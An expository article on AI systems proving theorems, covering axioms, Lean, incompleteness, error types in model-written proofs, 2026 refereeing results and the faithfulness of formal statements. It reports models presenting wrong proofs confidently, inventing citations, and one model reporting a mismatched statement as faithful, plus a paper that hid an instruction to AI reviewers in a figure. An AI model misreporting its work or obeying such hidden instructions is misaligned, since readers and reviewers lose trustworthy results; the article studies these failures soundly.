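# Deriving theorems from axioms with AI and keeping the results understandable to people

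## Axioms, proofs and what a machine can derive

Mathematicians justify a claim by deriving it from other claims, and those from others, until they reach statements they have agreed to assume. Those assumptions are axioms, and whatever follows from them is a theorem. People did all of this work until the 1950s, when computers began to share it. AI systems now derive theorems in large numbers. The Indian Express reported that the AI company OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts on October 6, 2026. According to OpenAI, 300 of the main results also exist in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. A mathematician could have good reason to believe those 300 results without understanding any of them.

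### Axiomatic systems

An axiomatic system consists of a formal language, axioms (statements in that language that are assumed without proof), and rules of inference for deriving further statements. One rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Another allows a particular object to replace a variable, so that what holds for every x holds for that object. A theorem is a statement derivable from the axioms in finitely many such steps, and the list of steps is its proof.

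The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A program can therefore decide whether any finite list of statements is a proof, but finding a proof is much harder.

The axioms for groups make a good small example. A group is a set of things together with an operation that combines any two of them, and xy stands for the result of combining x with y. Liu (2026), in *Abstract Algebra in Lean*, gives these axioms:

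- Associativity: (xy)z = x(yz) for all x, y and z.
- Identity: there is one element e such that ex = x for every x.
- Inverses: for each x there is an element x⁻¹ such that x⁻¹x = e.

The whole numbers, positive and negative, form a group under addition, with 0 as e. The ways of rearranging three books on a shelf also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Order matters for the books, since swapping the left pair and then the right pair turns ABC into BCA, while swapping the right pair first gives CAB.

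A system is *consistent* if no statement and its negation can both be derived in it. An inconsistent system is useless because every statement can be derived in it.

Rules are *sound* if they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The ordinary rules of logic are sound, so anything derivable from the group axioms holds in every group. Soundness also lets us show that a statement has no proof. No one can derive xy = yx from the group axioms, because the books satisfy all of the axioms but not that equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness above completeness for a reasoning program. An unsound program can draw false conclusions from true information, whereas an incomplete one only misses some truths.

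*Completeness* has two meanings. Rules of inference are complete if they suffice to derive, from any axioms, every statement that is true in all structures satisfying those axioms. In 1929 the logician Kurt Gödel proved this kind of completeness for the standard rules of first-order logic, in which "for every" and "there is" range over the elements of a structure but not over sets of elements. An axiomatic *system* is complete if for every statement of its language one can derive either the statement or its negation. The group axioms are not complete in this second sense, because one can derive neither xy = yx nor its negation from them. This suits algebraists, who want axioms that fit many different groups.

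### A theorem about groups

We can add an axiom that every element times itself is the identity, so xx = e for every x. The books no longer qualify, because moving the first book to the end of the shelf and then doing so again does not restore the original order. A row of light switches does qualify if each element is a choice of switches to flip, since flipping the same switches twice changes nothing. With the new axiom, xy = yx becomes a theorem.

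The usual proof is short. The product xy is an element of the group, so (xy)(xy) = e. Multiplying both sides by x on the left and y on the right gives x(xy)(xy)y = xey. The left side simplifies to yx because xx and yy are both e, and the right side is xy. Hence yx = xy.

This is an *informal proof*, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves steps for the reader to fill in. It shifts brackets without mentioning it. It also drops an e from the right-hand end of a product, although the identity axiom only covers an e on the left. A *formal proof* is a derivation written so exactly that a program can check every step against the rules, and it has to supply all of this. The missing fact, xe = x, takes four steps: xe = x(xx) = (xx)x = ex = x. Simplifying the left-hand side then takes nine:

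```
(x((xy)(xy)))y
  = (x(((xy)x)y))y     associativity
  = ((x((xy)x))y)y     associativity
  = (x((xy)x))(yy)     associativity
  = (x(x(yx)))(yy)     associativity
  = ((xx)(yx))(yy)     associativity
  = (e(yx))(yy)        xx = e
  = (e(yx))e           yy = e
  = (yx)e              ex = x
  = yx                 xe = x
```

Two more steps, replacing (xy)(xy) by e and then xe by x, take the same starting expression to xy. That makes fifteen steps for an argument most algebra students could do in their heads. The argument doesn't use the inverse axiom, because xx = e already makes every element its own inverse.

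### Proof assistants and language models

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or programs write formal proofs and have them checked. Well-known examples are Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and mathematicians have embraced it more widely than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using one to verify it. Programs built to find proofs are designed for speed and power, often at the expense of guaranteed soundness. A proof assistant requires a justification for every step, down to the axioms, and only its kernel, a small part of the program, can accept the result.

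The tutorial's first example is about as simple as a theorem can be: if two propositions both hold, one may also state them in the other order. A compact way of writing it in Lean is:

```
theorem swap_halves (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  have a : A := h.left
  have b : B := h.right
  And.intro b a
```

The top line is the *formal statement*, which is the claim, with all the definitions it uses, written in the language of the proof checker. In English, it reads, "Take any two propositions A and B, and suppose we have a proof h of 'A and B'. Then 'B and A' holds." The three lines below it are the proof, which reads, "The left half of h is a proof of A; call it a. The right half is a proof of B; call it b. Put b and a together in that order, and the result is a proof of 'B and A'."

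The theorem about groups is already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The Lean community's documentation page *Exponent of a group* states it as "Any group of exponent two is abelian", where "abelian" means that xy = yx for all x and y. The exponent of a group is the smallest positive number n such that multiplying n copies of any element gives e. The library's version therefore leaves out the group whose only element is e, which has exponent 1 but also satisfies xx = e. The omission is harmless here, but Lean would accept the proof even if nobody had noticed it, because Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches what someone had in mind.

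Current AI systems produce proofs differently. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Companies then train it further, for instance on problems whose answers they can check, which makes correct steps more common. But the program never has to match a step against a rule of inference before writing it, so a wrong step can read as fluently as a right one. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a model may generate a sequence of mathematical steps that are not all valid. Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were gone from its collection a day later, because a sign error in one had invalidated work that the other two relied on.

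### Two limits on any search

Logicians have known since the 1930s that there are things even the best possible proof search cannot do.

One limit on what a machine can derive comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Suppose an axiomatic system is consistent, a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms, and one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic in it. Then it contains statements that one can neither prove nor disprove in it. Seven axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication provide enough arithmetic. The group axioms were incomplete too, but one can repair that kind of gap by adding axioms. Adding axioms to a system covered by Gödel's theorem leaves it incomplete, as long as the extended system still meets the theorem's conditions.

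Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about what can be derived in a particular system. It does not show that some truths can never be proved, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a misunderstanding, and a common one. A statement that can't be proved in one system can always be proved in another, if only by adding it as an axiom. Goodstein's theorem is a less artificial example. It concerns certain sequences of whole numbers, all of which eventually reach 0. According to the same encyclopedia, Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it.

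The popular reading has some truth to it. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, yet they leave some truths of arithmetic unproved. Proving those would require axioms or methods that mathematicians do not currently regard as beyond question.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove its own consistency. This applies to the logic inside a proof assistant such as Lean, so any reason to trust that the logic is free of contradiction has to come from outside it.

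The other limit is that a search for a proof may never end. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program can go through all the strings in order, shortest first, and test whether each one proves the target statement. The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes this procedure, which will eventually find a proof if one exists. This could take extremely long, since an alphabet of 20 symbols already gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, although far more efficient searches are possible. If the statement has no proof, however, the program runs forever.

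In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that always halts and determines whether a statement of first-order logic is valid, meaning true in every structure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists, so first-order logic is called *undecidable*.

A program can search for a proof and, at the same time, for a structure in which the statement fails. If it tries to prove xy = yx from the group axioms without xx = e, the search for a proof will never end, but the search for a counterexample will soon find the six rearrangements of three books. Some statements, however, fail only in infinite structures, and no program can check an infinite structure element by element. So if a search has run for a month and found nothing, a proof may be an hour away or may not exist.

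Some substantial parts of mathematics have neither limit. Alfred Tarski showed that the first-order theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete and that a program can decide every statement in it. The same is true of first-order Euclidean geometry. The limits apply once a theory includes whole-number arithmetic, as most of mathematics does.

### What a reader may want from a proof

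A proof found by search and accepted by a proof assistant can still serve one reader well and others badly. One reader may only want to know that the claim is true, another wants to follow each step, and a third wants to know why the claim holds.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Nobody will read all of it, but it could be a very strong reason to believe the theorem. The blog post *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) questions the value of such gains. It asks whether Fermat's theorem will be any more true once someone has formalized it, and whether anyone would be satisfied by a checked but incomprehensible proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution would be easy to check).

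When Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way of packing spheres, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof but could not certify it as a whole. He turned to formal checking because human reading had failed to establish that the result was right. A formal check shows only that a result is correct, which does not make it interesting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich illustrated this to the Simons Foundation by remarking that the proof assistant Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

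Following every step of a proof is also different from knowing why those steps were chosen. Anyone with a little patience can verify the nine equations above, but may well see multiplying by x and y as a trick that happens to work and have no idea why anyone would think of it.

According to D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics*, mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain their results from proofs that merely prove them. The theorem that a group is commutative if xx = e for every x has a proof that seems explanatory. To undo two actions, one undoes the later one first, just as shoes come off before socks. So in any group, the inverse of xy is y⁻¹x⁻¹. If xx = e for every x, every element is its own inverse, so inverting xy reverses the order of its factors but leaves the product unchanged: xy = (xy)⁻¹ = y⁻¹x⁻¹ = yx.

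A reader who has seen this can also guess what happens if the extra axiom is xxx = e instead. Inverting an element can now change it, so the argument fails. The theorem fails too, since there is a group of 27 elements in which every element satisfies xxx = e and the order of multiplication still matters. It would be hard to guess this result from the nine equations.

No program tests whether a proof is explanatory in the way that Lean tests whether it is correct, and it is not obvious what such a program would test, because philosophers have not settled what makes a proof explanatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) treats whether explanation occurs within mathematics at all as a problem in its own right. How well a proof explains also depends a good deal on the reader. The shoes and socks analogy may help someone who doesn't know what an inverse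 is less than the row of equations does.

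## How proofs in ordinary language go wrong

Anyone can get a proof in ordinary prose from a language model within minutes. The proof is informal, so it omits steps, and a reader has to judge whether those steps could be filled in. Human proofs need the same judgement. *The Purpose of Proofs* points out that a referee decides subjectively whether a proof has enough detail, and that mathematicians usually accept one with minor, fixable errors even though strictly speaking it isn't a proof. Other errors are more serious. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a flaw that took Wiles another year to fix, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*.

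Experts were eager to go through Wiles's proof. They can't check every proof a model writes, so it helps to know which mistakes to expect and how common they are.

### Seven kinds of error

Each of the arguments in quotation marks is short and wrong.

- Invalid step: "In a group, suppose xx = e and yy = e. Then (xy)(xy) = (xx)(yy) = e." The rearrangement assumes that xy = yx. With three books on a shelf, swapping the left pair twice changes nothing, and neither does swapping the right pair twice. But swapping left, right, left, right turns ABC into CAB.
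- Condition dropped from a cited theorem: "A continuous function on an interval has a largest value. So 1/x has a largest value between 0 and 1." The real theorem covers only finite intervals that include both endpoints, and 1/x grows without limit near 0.
- Circular reasoning: "If a prime divides ab, it appears in the prime factorisation of ab, and so in that of a or b. Hence no number has two different prime factorisations." The words "the prime factorisation" already assume that there is only one.
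- Swapped quantifiers: "For every whole number there is a larger one. So there is a whole number larger than all the others." Quantifiers are the phrases "for every" and "there is", and their order matters.
- One word in two senses: "If xx = e for every x, the group has exponent two. A group of exponent two has at least two elements, so this one does." The first sentence uses "exponent two" loosely, while the second uses the strict sense, which leaves out the group whose only element is e.
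- Unproved "clearly": "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. Clearly it is always prime." For n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.
- Citation of a result that does not exist: "By Theorem 4.2 of Smith (2019), xy = yx in every group of 27 elements. So our group is commutative." Smith's theorem is made up. It is also false, because at least one group of 27 elements is not commutative.

### What referees found in 2026

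Early measurements of AI proofs used olympiad problems. For *Proof or Bluff?* in 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts grade full written solutions to that year's US olympiad. The best model got about a quarter of the marks, and the others got less than 5%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

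The best evidence from 2026 comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set questions whose answers they have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched it in February, limited the test to the last stage of research, when the question is fixed and only a proof is missing. The organisers did not plan to grade that round formally, and they soon found that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

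In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems, each with a known human proof of at most eight pages. The systems ran between May 28 and June 1, and each had 24 hours and no human help. In early June, thirty mathematicians reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each solution. An error counted as minor only if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix.

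The systems produced 39 solutions, one short of the full set because technical errors stopped one system from answering one problem. The editors rated 5 as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, so 17 passed (44%). Another 3 needed major revisions, and the other 19 were rejected. Nine of the rejected solutions came from Momus, a Princeton system whose developers reported that timeouts had corrupted its run. Without Momus, 16 of 29 passed.

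At least five of the 22 failures included an open admission that the proof was partial, which is much less harmful than a confident wrong proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was prompted not to return until it had a complete proof, passed five problems and failed five. The editors' summaries of its five failures mention no such admission.

Most of the errors listed above appear in the referees' reports. Asked to prove a theorem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem, for a proposition that the paper does not contain. The proposition was essentially the theorem itself, so the argument was also circular.

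On another problem, the same model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (with negligible exceptions). Those exceptions were the central difficulty, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. Momus applied a theorem about paper Möbius bands to maps that change lengths, which the theorem does not cover, and elsewhere it invented a definition for a technical term. It also asserted two inequalities about Guth's boxes. A referee showed that neither can hold at every size, because enlarging both boxes by a factor of c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵.

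Solutions repeatedly called a claim "clearly" true without proving it. They tended to cover routine matters in great detail and then skip over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Referees also flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least a dozen of the 39 solutions.

First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for its third batch, in October 2026, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which also gives the results. The base models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

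| System | Base model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (5 not submitted) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

This is a clear improvement on June, when ProofCouncil passed on six problems. Extra software around a model can help a lot, although MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra on its own. It also costs more. The ProofCouncil run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the GPT-6 Astra run. Siege could decline to submit a solution and did so five times, yet only three of the five solutions it submitted counted as correct.

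Ten problems is a small sample. Several other models had failed to solve the second-batch problems in half-hour trials, so the failure rates apply to new and difficult research questions. They would be far too pessimistic for standard textbook exercises.

### Good writing as a signal

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science that bad writing used to be a sign of bad mathematics, because a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "AI has broken that signal," he said, because an AI argument will look convincing whether it is right or wrong.

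The June reports largely support him. Referees found one rejected solution generally lucid and readable but missing its most crucial step. The editors rated another solution essentially flawless, though one of its referees called it "not well written". So a reader who judges proofs by style will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones.

The way a proof is written can still give some sign that it is wrong. Some of the rejected solutions contained sentences that the referees could not parse. An expert can also look at how the detail is distributed. If a solution devotes a page to something every specialist knows and only a sentence to the step that makes the problem hard, that sentence is the place to start checking.

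### Models as referees

Grading the second-batch solutions took thirty experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes checking prose proofs as extremely labour-intensive, which makes it tempting to give the job to another model.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, as judges of proofs, the best of the cheap models that anyone can download matched the leading commercial ones on pass-or-fail agreement, at 1–10% of the cost. With several judges, requiring a unanimous verdict made an acceptance more trustworthy, but a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. A cheap judge that matches an expensive one may still fall well short of an expert referee, particularly on research problems.

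A panel's verdict can also rest on fewer reviews than the record shows. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrongly declared a problem solved and three other models reviewed its proof. The system recorded three rejections, but only two were mathematical judgements. The third model had returned a software error, which the system stored as a rejection. The panel was right to reject this proof, but the same fault would have counted against a correct one.

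Some graders don't look at the proof at all. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used a second model to compare the results of its system, Ansatz, with the published answers, and it states that these grades are not proof reviews. A correct answer with a flawed proof could score well.

Authors can also try to manipulate a model that reads their work. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on a biomechanics paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher has retracted the paper. Authors could hide instructions in mathematical manuscripts in the same way.

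### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6 was far too large for the kind of refereeing that First Proof had organised. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that the company had tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. After the withdrawals, 719 main results remained, of which 300 (about 42%) have Lean proofs.

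That left 419 without one. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results not formalised in Lean might contain errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results had been published without full verification.

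The three manuscripts withdrawn on October 7 over a sign error had no Lean proofs. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing one outdated citation. Fakti reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, but Infobae, relying on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

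These 17 manuscripts are a little over 2% of the release, but that share is a poor guide to the true error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the part of the release without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without the failed attempts, nobody outside the company can work out how often this model writes a convincing proof that is wrong.

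Outside readers have struggled to understand some of OpenAI's proofs. A mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the citations, saying the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. These complaints don't show that the theorems are false, but readers who can't follow a proof can't find mistakes in it.

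### What prose is good for, and what a formal check adds

Despite this record, I think most mathematicians would agree that abandoning informal proofs altogether would be a mistake, for practical reasons as much as sentimental ones.

Proofs in prose are quicker to write than formal ones. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, according to an estimate by Tom Hales reported in The Indian Express. AI translation has cut such times drastically, but *The Purpose of Proofs* still raises the concern that formalising will take time away from finding new theorems. An author writing in prose can also take a definition from last month's paper and start proving things about it, whereas a formal proof has to wait until someone has written that definition, and everything it depends on, in Lean.

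People can read a proof in ordinary language, at least when it is well written. An author can say which step matters, leave out the steps every reader knows, and draw a picture. The First Proof referees strongly wished for pictures in the geometry solutions, none of which had any.

A formal check would remove most of the seven errors from the proof itself. Lean rejects invalid steps and requires a proof of every condition of a theorem before the theorem can be applied. A proof can use only results that are already in place, which rules out circular arguments. A step justified only by the word "clearly" passes only if Lean can complete it. Citing a made-up theorem fails because it isn't in the library, unless someone has added the claim as an axiom.

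Lean catches swapped quantifiers and ambiguous words inside a proof, but it doesn't detect when the formal statement being proved has its quantifiers in the wrong order or defines a word differently from the way readers use it. It also doesn't check whether an author has credited the people whose ideas the proof uses.

A formal proof may also differ from the paper published alongside it. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper are studying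 an argument that Lean has not checked.

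## Writing the claim so that it says what is meant

Lean doesn't check what a formal statement means, so somebody has to confirm that it matches the claim in the paper, a property called *faithfulness*. No program can confirm this conclusively, because the intended claim exists only in prose and in people's heads. Most of the work is careful reading, and even a one-line statement can need a lot of it.

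### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ. For a real number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, so ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which equals π²/6. The input s can also be a complex number, which has the form a + bi with i² = −1, where a is called the real part. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one way to extend ζ to all other complex numbers except 1 that keeps it differentiable. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

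Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes the version in Mathlib. That version has the five parts below, in this order, and arrows meaning "if … then" join the last four.

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "take any complex number s". Restricting s to real numbers would leave a claim that is easy to prove, since the only real zeros are the trivial ones.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` means "suppose the zeta function is 0 at s". This is only right if Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta` is right.
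- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means "suppose s is not a trivial zero". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, hence the n + 1. Without the "+ 1" the clause would also exclude s = 0, which would do no harm because ζ(0) = −1/2.
- `s ≠ 1` means "suppose s is not 1".
- `s.re = 1 / 2` means "then the real part of s is one half". For natural numbers, Lean rounds division down, so 1 / 2 would be 0. Here `s.re` is a real number, so Lean reads 1 / 2 as a real number too.

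The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function on the complex numbers in Lean has to have a value at every one of them. Mathematicians leave ζ undefined at s = 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so they wouldn't need the condition. Lean's library authors let functions take arbitrary "junk values" at such points. By the same convention, 1/0 = 0.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis nearly went wrong. When David Loeffler first announced the statement, it did not exclude s = 1, a gap that mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. Lean's value for ζ(1) was an unplanned result of an earlier step in the definition, where 1/(1 − 1) had become 0. If ζ(1) had also come out as 0, then s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and anyone could have disproved the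 formal statement in a few lines.

Loeffler and Stoll calculated that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. They also proved in Lean that the value isn't 0, so the original statement had been correct by luck. Adding s ≠ 1 makes no logical difference, but it spares the reader a long and delicate calculation.

That leaves the definition of `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib gives through an integral that looks nothing like the sum above. Two theorems together show that it is the right function. The Lean community's documentation includes a proof that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Loeffler and Stoll's project includes a proof of Euler's product formula, which fixes the function's values wherever the real part of s exceeds 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who trusts these theorems doesn't need to read the integral.

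### Dividing by zero and subtracting past it

Junk values can also make a false claim provable. On paper, the equation 1/x = 0 has no solution. Here is a complete Lean proof that it has one:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The solution is x = 0. This is consistent in Lean, whose "/" agrees with ordinary division except when the divisor is 0. But a reader who reads "/" as ordinary division will misunderstand the theorem.

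Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar trap. In Lean, the result must also be a natural number, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0. The claim that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is false, because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3.

Such mistakes occur in published collections of problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five collections used to test theorem-proving systems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings. Many may be false alarms, and the versions overlap, so one defect can count several times. But the checkers mechanically confirmed 398 of the warnings, for example by finding numbers that disprove the supposed theorem.

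### Four kinds of failure and a test for each

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd", which Lean accepts. Real cases are less obvious. CombiBench, one of the collections that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined, described the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 is smaller and counted as a period of every sequence, so the hypotheses could never all hold. One can rule out a contradiction by giving an example and proving in Lean that it meets all the hypotheses. Whole sets of axioms can have the same problem, including those Gödel wrote for an argument that God exists.

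**A definition can apply to nothing, to everything or to the wrong things.** In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI system translate a theorem about which functions have a logarithm. One condition is that the function turns every loop into one that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The translation required only that at least one such loop exist. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition excluded nothing.

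The test is to prove easy consequences and check whether they are true. This translation implies that the function f(z) = z has a logarithm on the complex plane without 0, but that function is a standard example of one that has no logarithm there. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of problems stated in Lean, recommends supplying proved test lemmas with every new definition. Of the collection's 7,559 statements, 2,752 are tests or basic facts about definitions.

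**A missing condition.** Another textbook claim in *Beyond Compilation* is that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the translation left this out. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so careful readers can miss such an error.

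Trying to prove the negation of a formal statement tests whether the statement expresses the intended claim. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on their statements to look for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. A failed search for a disproof is much weaker evidence than a disproof, because the search may have been too short.

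The hardest failure to catch is a formal statement that is weaker than the famous theorem it is named after, because the statement is true, its hypotheses can hold, and all its easy consequences are correct. The best test is to have a second person translate the Lean back into prose, then compare the result with the original theorem. The translator should not know which theorem it is meant to be, since someone who recognises a famous theorem may write down the familiar version from memory.

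Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, found a gap of this kind while reviewing 201 main results from OpenAI's mathematics release. One manuscript claims that there is a *two-dimensional* complex, a shape built by gluing triangles together, with certain properties. The Lean theorem proves that a complex with those properties exists, but it doesn't require two dimensions. Its top line is only:

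```
theorem main : MainStatement
```

Everything that matters is in the definition of `MainStatement` and the definitions it uses. Shen and colleagues traced these with a program, which cut the number of declarations to read from 4,550 to 24. OpenAI had disclosed that the Lean version leaves out the dimension, but GPT-6 Astra, with access to the whole project, still reported that the statement matched the claim.

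Shen and colleagues have a model compare the objects, hypotheses, quantifiers, constants, conclusion and definitions separately and quote evidence for each judgement. They have not yet measured whether this catches more errors than giving a reviewer the whole project.

Sometimes a formal statement is wrong because the text it translates is flawed. Formal Conjectures has fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In at least 83% of them, the original text was clear and accurate and the mistake was made in translation, but some of the others exposed gaps in the source. Attempts to formalise problem 978 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

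*OpenFrontiers* (2026) combines two of these tests. For each of 200 Lean statements, one AI reviewer compared the statement with its source clause by clause, while another looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. After up to two rounds of repairs, 139 statements passed both reviews, and the other 61 had only minor problems. This result would be more convincing if a mathematician read a sample of the statements, given what Astra missed.

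It also helps if the statement exists before the proof. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations uses the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes such as notation, so the company had no chance to tailor the claim to its proof. Another option is to choose claims that are easy to state. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on open problems, uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers for this reason.

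### How accurate machine translation is

*Autoformalization* is machine translation of informal statements or proofs into a formal language. A translated statement is much harder to score than a proof. According to *FormalRx* (2026), early evaluations checked whether the output compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, or compared its wording with a reference translation. Neither method works well, because all the wrong statements above would compile and a correct statement can be written in many ways.

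Zhang and colleagues instead used language models to judge translations of 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59 translations, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times. It rarely passed a bad translation, but it rejected some good ones. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 76–91% of cases, so the rule did about as well as another person would have.

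| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87% | 58% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% | 3 of 29 |

The rejections here are translations that compiled but did not pass. Human reviewers sorted the ones from GPT-5.2 with tools, and two AI models sorted the rest.

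The most useful tool for GPT-5.2 was feedback from Lean, which let it see error messages and try again. With this tool alone, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number accepted as faithful rose only from 45 to 127. A model that keeps rewriting a statement until Lean accepts it may lose the intended meaning while fixing the error.

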